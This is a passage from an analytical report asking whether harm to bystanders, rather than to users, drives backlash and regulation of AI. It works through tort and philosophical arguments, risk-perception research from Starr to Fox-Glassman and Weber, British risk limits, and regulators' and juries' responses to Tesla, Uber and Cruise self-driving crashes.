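# Harm to users and harm to bystanders: which kind turns the public and lawmakers against a technology

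## Who counts as a user and who as a bystander?

A technology can injure the people who use it, people who have nothing to do with it, or both. Law and moral philosophy often treat these injuries differently, mainly because a user has usually agreed to some risk and a bystander has not. Whether voters and legislators also treat them differently is an empirical question, and the answer would help predict which failures of artificial intelligence (AI) are likely to lead to legislation.

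Two fatal car crashes show the difference between a user who chose to let a car steer and a bystander who made no such choice. In May 2016, a Tesla steering itself under the company's Autopilot system ran beneath a truck trailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, whom Automotive Fleet identified as Joshua Brown, aged 40. In March 2018, an Uber test car under software control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported that the software's design took no account of jaywalkers.

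The bystander hypothesis is that, other things equal, harm to bystanders provokes a stronger response than harm to users. The response may be backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition that shows up in polls, protests, boycotts, votes or lawsuits. It may also be regulatory, meaning an investigation, suspension, recall, fine, rule or statute. The Brown and Herzberg crashes illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it, because they differed in more than who was harmed. Brown owned a car on general sale, while Herzberg was hit by an experimental one with a paid operator at the wheel.

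### Four groups

A user is a person who chooses to operate, ride in, take or interact with a technology. A bystander, or third party, is a person who did not choose to use the technology but can be harmed by it. Brown's case shows that this division is too coarse. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention. It also said that the design of the automation let Brown disengage from driving for long periods, against the manufacturer's warnings. Brown agreed to some risk, but how much his agreement counts depends on what he understood and on how far the design encouraged him to stop paying attention.

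Courts handle this problem through the doctrine of assumption of risk, under which a person who knowingly and freely takes on a danger may lose some or all of the right to compensation if harmed by it. Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, draws a similar test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone who is harmed may have no complaint if she had ample warning and a genuine opportunity to avoid the harm. Consent is defective if the user is a child, was misinformed or had no real alternative.

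Bystanders also fall into two groups, making four in all. Some are identifiable individuals, and others share a harm so widely that no one stands out as the victim.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting users | Adults who know the main risk and could do without the technology | A passenger who knowingly orders a driverless taxi; Brown, on balance |
| Users with defective consent | Children, misinformed users, users with no real alternative | A child talking to a chatbot |
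| Identifiable bystanders | Particular people who did not choose the technology | A pedestrian; another driver; an unborn child whose mother takes a drug; a job applicant screened by software; a person shown in a faked image; a household beside a data centre |
| The public at large | Everyone who shares a diffuse harm or a risk that could fall on anyone | Residents across a region whose power bills rise because of data centres; the possible victims of a major AI disaster |

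Several of these placements can be disputed. The taxi passenger does not maintain the car or know much about its software, and if driverless taxis were his only way home, his consent would not be fully free. Someone who lives near a data centre is an identifiable bystander when she complains about noise, but a member of the public when she complains about her electricity bill.

Because unborn children cannot choose to take a risk, research ethicists count them among the third parties at risk when scientists deliberately infect volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* gives this risk as a reason to exclude pregnant women. But a drug taken during pregnancy reaches the child through a user, who took it for her own benefit. If the manufacturer misled her, one dose can injure both a user whose consent was defective and a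 bystander, so a disaster of this kind belongs in more than one row of the table.

A motorist accepts the ordinary dangers of the road and imposes some of them on everyone else. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) compares the degree of risk that the two parties impose on each other. By that measure, a pedestrian hit by a car has a stronger claim than a motorist hit by one. But the motorist did not choose the other car's software, so he is still a bystander to its failures.

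The job applicant is more like a bystander than a user, even though she may type her answers straight into the program, because the employer chose it and she can refuse only by giving up her chance at the job. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly notes that biases in the software courts use to assess defendants before trial are more likely to hurt the accused than the buyers. A person in a faked image is as clearly a bystander as Herzberg was, but a user usually intends that harm, so lawmakers can target the user and leave the software's maker alone.

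### Reasons for protecting bystanders more

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Others may reason or plead with a man who endangers himself, but they may not force him for his own physical or moral good. Mill excluded children from this harm principle. He also required that anyone else affected by the conduct give "free, voluntary, and undeceived" consent, which neither a misled customer nor a pedestrian has given. The principle limits what the state may do to the person taking the risk, but it protects a company that sells him the means less strongly.

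Economists make a similar distinction when they call a harm an external cost, or externality, if it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. A buyer who fears injury can pay less or buy elsewhere, which gives the manufacturer a reason to spend money on safety. A pedestrian can do neither, so the manufacturer will spend too little on protecting her unless liability or regulation gives it another reason to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* extends the argument to future generations, who cannot penalise a company at all.

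Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, and AI agents make that harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program that places a harmful order. The vendor's web page, the retrieval step that admitted the page, the model that followed it and the program's authority to buy all contributed to the harm. Without a record of each step, no court can divide liability for the damage.

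In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers and dealers are strictly liable to bystanders, who therefore don't have to prove fault. Sandra Elmore's station wagon, with 2,751 miles on it, apparently dropped its drive shaft, swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. The trial court dismissed both women's claims, but the Supreme Court revived them. The judges reasoned that a buyer can at least inspect a car and choose a reputable seller, while a bystander ordinarily can do neither. They thought that "if anything" bystanders deserved greater protection than buyers, but held only that they were owed the same protection.

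Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) proposed to make developers of very large AI models strictly liable for certain injuries to a "non-user". The injury had to come from conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it, and that the user neither intended nor could have anticipated. A House committee held the bill for further study that February, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). Two of the bill's three sponsors later sponsored Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which drops the word "non-user" and covers users' injuries too.

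Another argument is that whoever creates a risk should bear it. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control through freak circumstances and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or carry its owner into a ravine. He argues that programmers should by default direct the danger to the owner. The owner knew, or should have known, that using the car might one day force such a choice. He could have stayed off the road without unreasonable hardship, and he went voluntarily. The sunbather, if hit, would suffer for a risk that he chose to take. Because a careful owner bears so little responsibility, Kauppinen would consider letting chance decide, with perhaps a four in five chance that the car risks the owner's life and a one in five chance that it risks the sunbather's.

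Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that such an owner did nothing different from other owners and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck clears the owner of blame, but someone must still bear the burden, and it is fairer for that to be the person whose choice created the danger. The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a similar rule that those who take part in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

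Carmakers have a commercial reason to put occupants' safety ahead of bystanders'. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety*, quote Christoph von Hugo, then a Mercedes-Benz manager, on what a car should do if it can be sure of saving only one person: "Save the one in the car". They note that the occupant is the likely customer and that the car has better data about occupants, so a company could keep improving their safety while neglecting everyone outside. They add that companies are running a large experiment on public roads without anything close to informed consent from the people who walk and cycle there. Because those people neither chose the risk nor can easily escape it, it is an imposed risk.

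### Objections

Bystander status is not decisive. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) rejects Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who gains from the risky activity. Both usually favour the bystander, but not always. Carelessness weakens a claim to protection. In one of Kauppinen's examples, three young men race out in front of a truck after a party, and he concludes that the driver must not swerve into a lone man on the footpath to save them. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Borenstein and colleagues observe that blame fell first on her, then on the operator and only later on the technology.

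Users often have little real choice about whether to consent. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote that drivers disclose their data voluntarily only where serious alternatives exist, and it pointed to search engines and social networks as a warning. A user who clicks "agree" because everyone she knows is on the service has given only weak consent. If most users are in her position, the moral difference between users and bystanders is small.

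A user's death also hurts other people. Mill considered this objection in *On Liberty*, conceding that no one is "an entirely isolated being" and that whoever ruins himself injures those who depend on him. He answered that society may step in only when the conduct breaks a definite duty or threatens definite damage to an individual or the public. It may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but it may not punish anyone simply for being drunk. This is a respectable ethical position but a doubtful forecast of politics, because grieving relatives can sue, campaign and testify whether or not the victim owed them a duty.

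Existing law does not always protect bystanders more than users. In US medical research, participants have more formal protection than bystanders, such as a neighbour who might catch a disease from an infected volunteer. US standards require researchers to tell participants the risks and let them refuse, but set no specific limit on the risks to non-participants and do not require their consent, according to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*.

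### Three claims to test

The bystander hypothesis bundles together three claims, which could turn out differently.

The *attitude claim* is that people find a risk less acceptable, and are more opposed to the technology that causes it, when the risk falls on bystanders rather than users. An experiment would count against this claim if it held the number and likelihood of deaths fixed and found no difference in attitudes. It would also count against the claim if the difference disappeared once researchers controlled for how catastrophic or uncontrollable the hazard seemed.

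The *response claim* is that officials act faster and more severely after harm to bystanders than after harm to users. One can test it by measuring the time from the harm to the first official act, and how much that act restricts the technology. Comparable cases in which harm to users brought an equally quick and severe response would count against the claim, and medicines and children's use of online platforms are likely sources of such cases. A defender can reply that those users were children or had been misled, and that the real distinction is between consenting users and everyone else. This amendment is reasonable if the facts that made consent defective existed before the response. If every user whose injury led to a law is classed as non-consenting afterwards, no evidence could refute the claim. Members of the public at large are bystanders by definition, but a harm spread thinly over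 millions may leave nobody angry enough to demand action. If officials ignore such harms, the claim would apply only to identifiable bystanders.

The *form claim* is that harm to users should lead mostly to warnings and labels, and harm to bystanders to bans and permits. A warning or label can help a user decide while leaving the decision with him, as Mill wanted, but a label inside a car does not protect a pedestrian. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB urged Arizona in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* to make developers apply for permission before testing, which fits the claim. Bans and permits meant mainly to protect willing adult users would count against it, as would rules that require bystanders to protect themselves. Borenstein and colleagues discuss proposals of the second kind, including a requirement that cyclists carry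 electronic devices so that automated cars can detect them.

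## Do people object more to risks they did not choose?

The best-known evidence that people object more to risks they did not choose comes from Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1969 he argued in the journal *Science* that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those they don't. Later researchers found that this ratio depends heavily on how one handles the data. Surveys offer more direct evidence, but in them it is hard to separate the effect of choice from the effects of other things people fear.

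### Starr's thousandfold gap

Starr used accident records, rather than people's stated opinions, to infer how much risk they will accept. He assumed that society reaches, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. Researchers call this the revealed preference method.

For each activity, he divided deaths by the hours people spent exposed to it, which gave a risk of death per hour. He classed an activity as involuntary if a controlling body, rather than the person at risk, set the options. He then estimated each activity's yearly benefit in money, using what the average participant spent on a voluntary activity, such as hunting or skiing, and what an involuntary one added to the average person's income. He plotted risk against benefit and drew a separate curve for each group.

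Starr found that, for the same benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. For both kinds, accepted risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Starr also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

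For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, almost a quarter of national output per head. Suppose, in round numbers, that electricity kills 2,000 people a year in a country of 200 million. Everyone is exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year, about 1.75 trillion hours in total, so the risk is one death in 876 million hours. Starr's ratio implies that people would accept a hobby worth the same $1,000 at 1,000 times that rate, or one death in 876,000 hours.

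Starr was more cautious than many of the people who quoted him. After the geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticised the paper in a newspaper column, Starr (1970) wrote to him that he had stressed the "approximate and exploratory nature of the analysis". He had tried to describe a historical balance, not to recommend a standard, and had counted deaths as a first step towards counting other harms. But he called the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure a principal point of the paper.

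### The same data, refitted

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) tried to reproduce Starr's results from his own data. Starr had based the cube rule partly on miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. But miners would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe pit, so Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay. The remainder rose in direct proportion to the risk. The best fit for Starr's voluntary activities was a power of 1.8 instead of 3, and for the involuntary ones it was about 6.

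The involuntary curve rested on only four points. One of these, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so Starr placed it arbitrarily along the benefit axis. The other three, motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power, are too few to establish a curve. They are also a poor test of the bystander hypothesis because they do not separate bystanders from users. Airline passengers are users, and so are drivers, even those with no other way to get to work.

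If the two curves have different powers, the ratio between them changes with the benefit, and the curves cross. With powers of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the gap by a factor of about 18, so a thousandfold gap would disappear once the benefit was about five times higher.

Moving one point can undermine the result just as much. Otway and Cohen suggested valuing electricity by the output of the utility industry, which gives about $100 per person instead of $1,000. Under the cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in accepted risk, which is as large as the entire gap Starr reported. They argued only that an equally reasonable assumption could change the result greatly, not that $100 was the right figure.

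Accident records also don't show what people agreed to. People act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, and the records measure neither their perceptions nor what they knew. Starr noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, and he thought this probably reflected society's judgement of an acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people could afford cars. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger play an important part in whether people accept it, but they objected to using Starr's data to quantify that part.

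### Asking people directly

Psychologists instead surveyed people, using what they call the psychometric method. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), with almost the same questions and a more varied American sample.

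In both studies, some participants judged each item's risk of death and others judged its benefit to society. Everyone then said whether the current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. Last, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

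Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so factor analysis can replace the nine scales with a few underlying factors. Two were enough in both studies. Researchers usually call one unknown risk, because it groups hazards that people see as new, delayed and poorly understood. The other is dread, which in most later studies groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. A scale's loading on a factor, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the scale and the factor go together.

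The 1978 results gave Starr little support. Involuntariness loaded heavily on the "unknown" factor and hardly at all on the "dread" factor. Its correlation with perceived risk was only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for the dread scale. Participants also said in half of their judgements that an activity should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk.

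Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argued in *Facts and Fears* that people object to involuntary risks largely because those risks also tend to be dreaded and potentially catastrophic. Ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber later collected make this plausible. Nuclear power scored 5.1 out of 7 for involuntariness, but it also scored 6.0 for killing many people at once and 5.3 for dread. Skiing scored 1.6, 2.5 and 2.2 respectively. If people want stricter rules for nuclear power than for skiing, the comparison can't show whether they object to the lack of choice or to the prospect of a disaster.

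### Has choice come to matter more?

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions, leaving 42 who judged benefits and 33 who judged risks. People ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as people had 35 years earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But they were more relaxed about the risks than the earlier group, and said an item should be safer in only 26% of judgements.

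The dread factor now accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%, and involuntariness now loaded as strongly on it as on the unknown-risk factor.

| Scale, from low end to high end | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
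| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Common to dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |

Fox-Glassman and Weber read this as a sign that dread now reflects lack of choice more than it used to. They add that neither sample was large enough for a quantitative comparison, and that Slovic's studies in the 1980s had already placed involuntary risks under dread.

Another reason for doubt is that factor analysis can place its axes differently in two sets of data even when the scales are related in much the same way. Multiplying two scales' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that the factors imply between the scales. For involuntariness and the dread scale, this correlation fell from about 0.61 in 1978 to about 0.46 in 2013, so by this measure the link between lack of choice and dread weakened.

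Fox-Glassman and Weber's regression is a better argument for the importance of choice. It estimates the effect of each scale while holding the other eight constant. Each one-point move towards involuntary added 10.2 points to perceived risk, for which average scores ranged from 17 to 77. Dread and catastrophic potential had no significant effect of their own. Taken at face value, this reverses the 1980 finding, but nine scales are hard to separate using only 30 items, and involuntariness had a correlation of 0.80 with lack of control. The regression also implies that people see a hazard as *riskier* the more they can control it, which suggests that the estimates are fragile.

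People can also see a risk as large and still accept it, and the attitude claim is about acceptance. Participants wanted skiing, one of the most voluntary items on the list, to be 7 to 12 times safer, but wanted electric power, one of the least voluntary, to be only 1.1 to 1.2 times safer. The sample was so small that a few extreme answers could have produced the skiing figure, but these figures give no evidence that people demanded more safety wherever they had less choice. This may be partly because involuntary risks tend to come with large benefits. Electric power had the highest benefit score of all 30 items, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that society is more likely to impose a risk when the benefit is high.

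The main weakness of these surveys as a test of the bystander hypothesis is that participants rated each hazard as a whole, rather than rating the risk to each group of victims. Participants read that motor vehicles endanger drivers, passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, and were asked to choose a rating near the middle of the scale if people take some of the risks voluntarily and others involuntarily. Motor vehicles scored 3.0. Because that score combines risks that drivers choose with risks that pedestrians don't, it can't show whether people object more to a pedestrian's death than to a driver's.

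### What an accident signals

Slovic also suggested that accidents can alarm the public because people treat them as signals of future trouble, an explanation that doesn't depend on who the victim was. Risk analysts had often modeled an accident's harm to society as *N* to the power α, where *N* is the number of deaths. If α is 1, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 2, the single accident is 100 times worse. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that no function of the death toll alone is adequate, partly because it leaves out what people take an accident to signal.

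A train crash can kill dozens of people without changing anyone's view of trains, because people already know roughly how and how often trains crash. But a small failure in an unfamiliar technology can convince them that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought. Slovic and his colleagues found that people judged accidents to be more serious when the hazard scored high on dread and unknown risk. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) ask why risks that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. They argue that a technical estimate of the hazard isn't enough to predict the public's reaction, because psychology and culture affect how people interpret the hazard.

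People may react more strongly to bystander harm because of what it signals about their own risk, even if nobody cares about consent as such. When a product kills a user, other users learn something about their own risk, but everyone else can feel safe by staying away from it. People who would never buy the product lose that reassurance when it kills a bystander. The same reasoning predicts exceptions. The public learns almost nothing new when an ordinary driver kills a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian did not choose the risk. A patient killed by a medicine taken exactly as directed did choose to take it, but her death may alarm everyone who has the same medicine at home.

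Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power went from an extreme case on the "unknown" factor to tenth out of 30, but people still rated it the most involuntary of all. Familiarity can evidently make a technology seem less mysterious without giving people more choice about it.

### A tenfold gap in British rules

Regulators who want to treat chosen and imposed risks differently have to decide by how much. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work and in hazardous industries, treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.

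This tenfold gap is much smaller than Starr's, but Starr counted risk per hour and the British limits are per year. A hobbyist may spend 100 hours a year on a dangerous sport, while someone living near a power station or chemical plant may be at risk for all 8,760 hours. The table converts both gaps, using the electricity example above and assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

| Person | Risk of death per hour | Risk of death per year |
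|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, by Starr's ratio | 1 in 876,000 | 1 in 8,760 |
| Electricity user, in the example | 1 in 876 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Gap* | *1,000 times* | *about 11 times* |
| Worker at the British limit | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Member of the public at the British limit | 1 in 88 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| *Gap* | *about 44 times* | *10 times* |

Measured over a year, Starr's ratio and the British one can come out almost the same. The match is partly luck, because a hobbyist who spent 500 hours a year on his sport would face about 57 times the electricity user's risk instead of 11. But per hour, the British gap is less than a twentieth of Starr's.

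One would expect the British gap to be smaller, because workers are less willing volunteers than skiers. They are paid for taking the risk and usually know something about it, but they may not be able to find another job. The British figures are also ceilings set by officials, not measurements of what people accept. Employers must still reduce risks below the ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable, and most industries operate well under it.

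The British regulator has a separate rule for catastrophes. It regards an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This rule depends on the size of the disaster, while the tenfold gap depends on who bears the risk. Starr's curves mixed these two factors. The British limits show that at least one government thought imposed risk deserved stricter treatment in its own right, but not whether the public agreed with the size of the gap.

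### What AI surveys can and cannot show

To separate the effect of choice from that of dread, researchers need an experiment that describes the same failure to everyone and changes only who is harmed. They have run such experiments on car crashes. For AI more generally, no survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only whether the victim was a user or an outsider.

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI and want it regulated. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 82% already agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

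We can't tell from these answers which victims people had in mind. Someone who uses a chatbot at work may also fear losing her job to one, or finding her face in a faked video, and a general question about AI doesn't separate these fears. Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 separate problems, and people gave high priority to surveillance, false content online, cyberattacks and data privacy. But a cyberattack and a privacy breach differ in how likely they seem, how much damage they do and who is responsible, as well as in whether the victim used the technology. The ranking is therefore open to the same objection as the comparison between skiing and nuclear power.

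A better test might describe a program that recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. Half the participants would read that the patient had consulted the program herself, and half that her doctor had used it without telling her. The death, the error and the novelty of the technology would be the same in both versions. Participants would say how acceptable the program was and whether the government should restrict it. The second version adds a doctor whom people could blame instead of the software. A third version, in which the doctor used the program with the patient's informed consent, would help separate blame for the doctor from concern about consent.

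## How have authorities responded to deaths inside and outside automated cars?

Automated cars allow a fairer comparison than skiing and nuclear power do, because similar technology has injured drivers, passengers and people outside the car. American officials have usually acted faster and more severely when the victim was outside. But in the cases that drew the harshest responses, a company was operating the car, whereas Tesla's customers were legally the drivers of their own cars. That difference seems to explain much of why officials responded differently.

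### Seven years from Brown's death to a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety rules and can order recalls, opened an inquiry into Autopilot 52 days after Joshua Brown's death. It closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency noted that Autopilot required a driver's full attention and that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. It also reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after the company added automatic steering. A consultancy, Quality Control Systems, later showed that this figure depended on incomplete mileage data.

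The NTSB can only make recommendations. In September 2017 it urged Tesla and other carmakers to stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, but Tesla kept letting drivers turn on Autopilot almost anywhere.

In August 2021 NHTSA opened the inquiry that eventually led to a recall, after 11 Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. These crashes endangered police officers and firefighters as well as the people in the Teslas, so we can't attribute the inquiry to harm to either group alone. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States.

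The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver's attention. That fits the form claim, which predicts warnings after harm to users, but a warning that makes a driver look up also protects people in front of the car. By April 2024, crashes in updated cars had led NHTSA to open another inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

### Uber and Cruise

Doug Ducey, then Arizona's governor, had publicly welcomed Uber to the state, but he suspended its tests eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The order had little immediate effect because Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, but the company closed its Arizona operation two months later and gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment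 in 2023.

In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

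The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two legal grounds for suspending Cruise. One was that its cars were not safe for public operation, because pulling over with a person underneath had increased the risk of further injury. The other was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. At a meeting the day after the crash, the DMV saw footage that ended when the taxi first stopped, and it received the rest only on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shared the full video with regulators. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that poor internet connections had disrupted some showings, and that the staff had not said aloud that the car dragged the person.

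The timing can't show whether the injury or Cruise's omission mattered more, because the missing footage revealed the worst of the injury and the omission at once. An earlier episode helps separate the two. Smart Cities Dive reported that two Cruise cars had collisions in August 2023, within days of the company winning permission to carry passengers around the clock. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Nobody had accused it of hiding anything. The dragging was a worse injury than those in August, but the comparison suggests that the missing footage helped turn a fleet cut into a shutdown. The fines that followed were for misreporting, including $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a federal criminal case. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped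 funding its taxi business in December 2024.

The human driver hit the woman first and then fled, but the incident led to no new restriction on ordinary cars. She was a bystander to both vehicles. Officials reacted to the automated car, whose role in the accident seemed to reveal something new, as Slovic's work on accidents as signals would predict.

### Victim or control?

Two less famous crashes help separate the effect of the victim's role from the effect of who was driving. In one of them, in August 2023, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the taxi's passenger, a user, was injured. The DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet the next day.

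The other crash killed Johna Story, aged 71, in November 2023. She had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around an earlier accident when a Tesla hit her at high speed. The car was using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system that, despite its name, required a supervising driver. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. NHTSA opened an inquiry almost 11 months later, by which time it knew of three other crashes in poor visibility. That inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*.

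The table lists the first restriction that officials imposed or requested after each crash, or NHTSA's first defect inquiry if no restriction came before it. Federal investigators were already looking into the Uber crash and the October Cruise crash when the states acted.

| Crash | Person harmed | Who was driving | First restriction, or inquiry if none | Delay | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
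| Tesla, May 2016 | Driver killed | Owner, with Autopilot | Federal inquiry | 52 days | Closed without a recall |
| Uber, March 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Software, with a paid operator | Arizona suspends testing | 8 days | Uber leaves Arizona |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Passenger injured | Software | California asks for half the fleet | 1 day | Cruise complies |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pedestrian badly injured | Software | California suspends permits | 22 days | Cruise's taxi business closes |
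| Tesla, November 2023 | Pedestrian killed | Owner, with Full Self-Driving | Federal inquiry | Almost 11 months | Inquiry grows to 3.2 million cars |

The victim's role doesn't seem to decide how authorities respond. Story was a bystander, like Herzberg, but authorities responded more slowly to Story's death than to the death of Brown, who was using the car. California acted within a day of the Cruise passenger's injury, even though the passenger had chosen to ride in a robotaxi. That case is weaker evidence because the city was already complaining that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews. Still, the two Tesla cases resemble each other more than either resembles the Cruise cases.

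One reason for the difference is that Cruise was legally easier to stop. A company needs California's permission to run cars without drivers, so the DMV could stop Cruise by suspending its permit. Tesla owners need only a driving licence to use Autopilot. To restrict it, NHTSA must show that it is defective, and almost every crash can also be blamed on an inattentive driver. California did pursue Tesla, but over its advertising. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers about what its cars could do, and in December 2025 it told Tesla to change its marketing or face a suspension of its licence to sell cars. Disabling Autopilot would also have affected more people, since it would have taken a feature away from two million owners, while suspending Cruise inconvenienced a few thousand passengers.

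Another reason is psychological. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. Every victim was a pedestrian, so people can't have blamed the machine less because they cared less about victims who had chosen the technology. Awad and his colleagues predicted that the public would underreact to faults in shared-control cars, and doubted that juries could be relied on to set safety standards for them.

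Shared control therefore explains more of Tesla's milder treatment than the victim's role does, but not all of it. Herzberg's death also involved a human who should have been watching the road, and Arizona still acted within eight days. A governor may find it easier to halt an experiment than a product on general sale, or a pedestrian's death may itself add some urgency, but five cases are too few to settle the question.

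### Juries and the Benavides verdict

Jury verdicts seem at first to support the bystander hypothesis more strongly. Tesla won its early trials over injuries to people inside its cars, then lost heavily over a bystander's death.

Tesla won what was thought to be the first Autopilot case to reach trial (Nayak and Schneider, 2023). Justine Hsu, who suffered facial injuries, said that Autopilot had steered her into the central divider of a Los Angeles street, but the jury found Tesla not at fault. Later that year another California jury considered the death of Micah Lee, whose car left a freeway and hit a tree. His two passengers, one aged eight, were badly hurt, and the plaintiffs asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). The jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three (Carrier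 Management, 2023).

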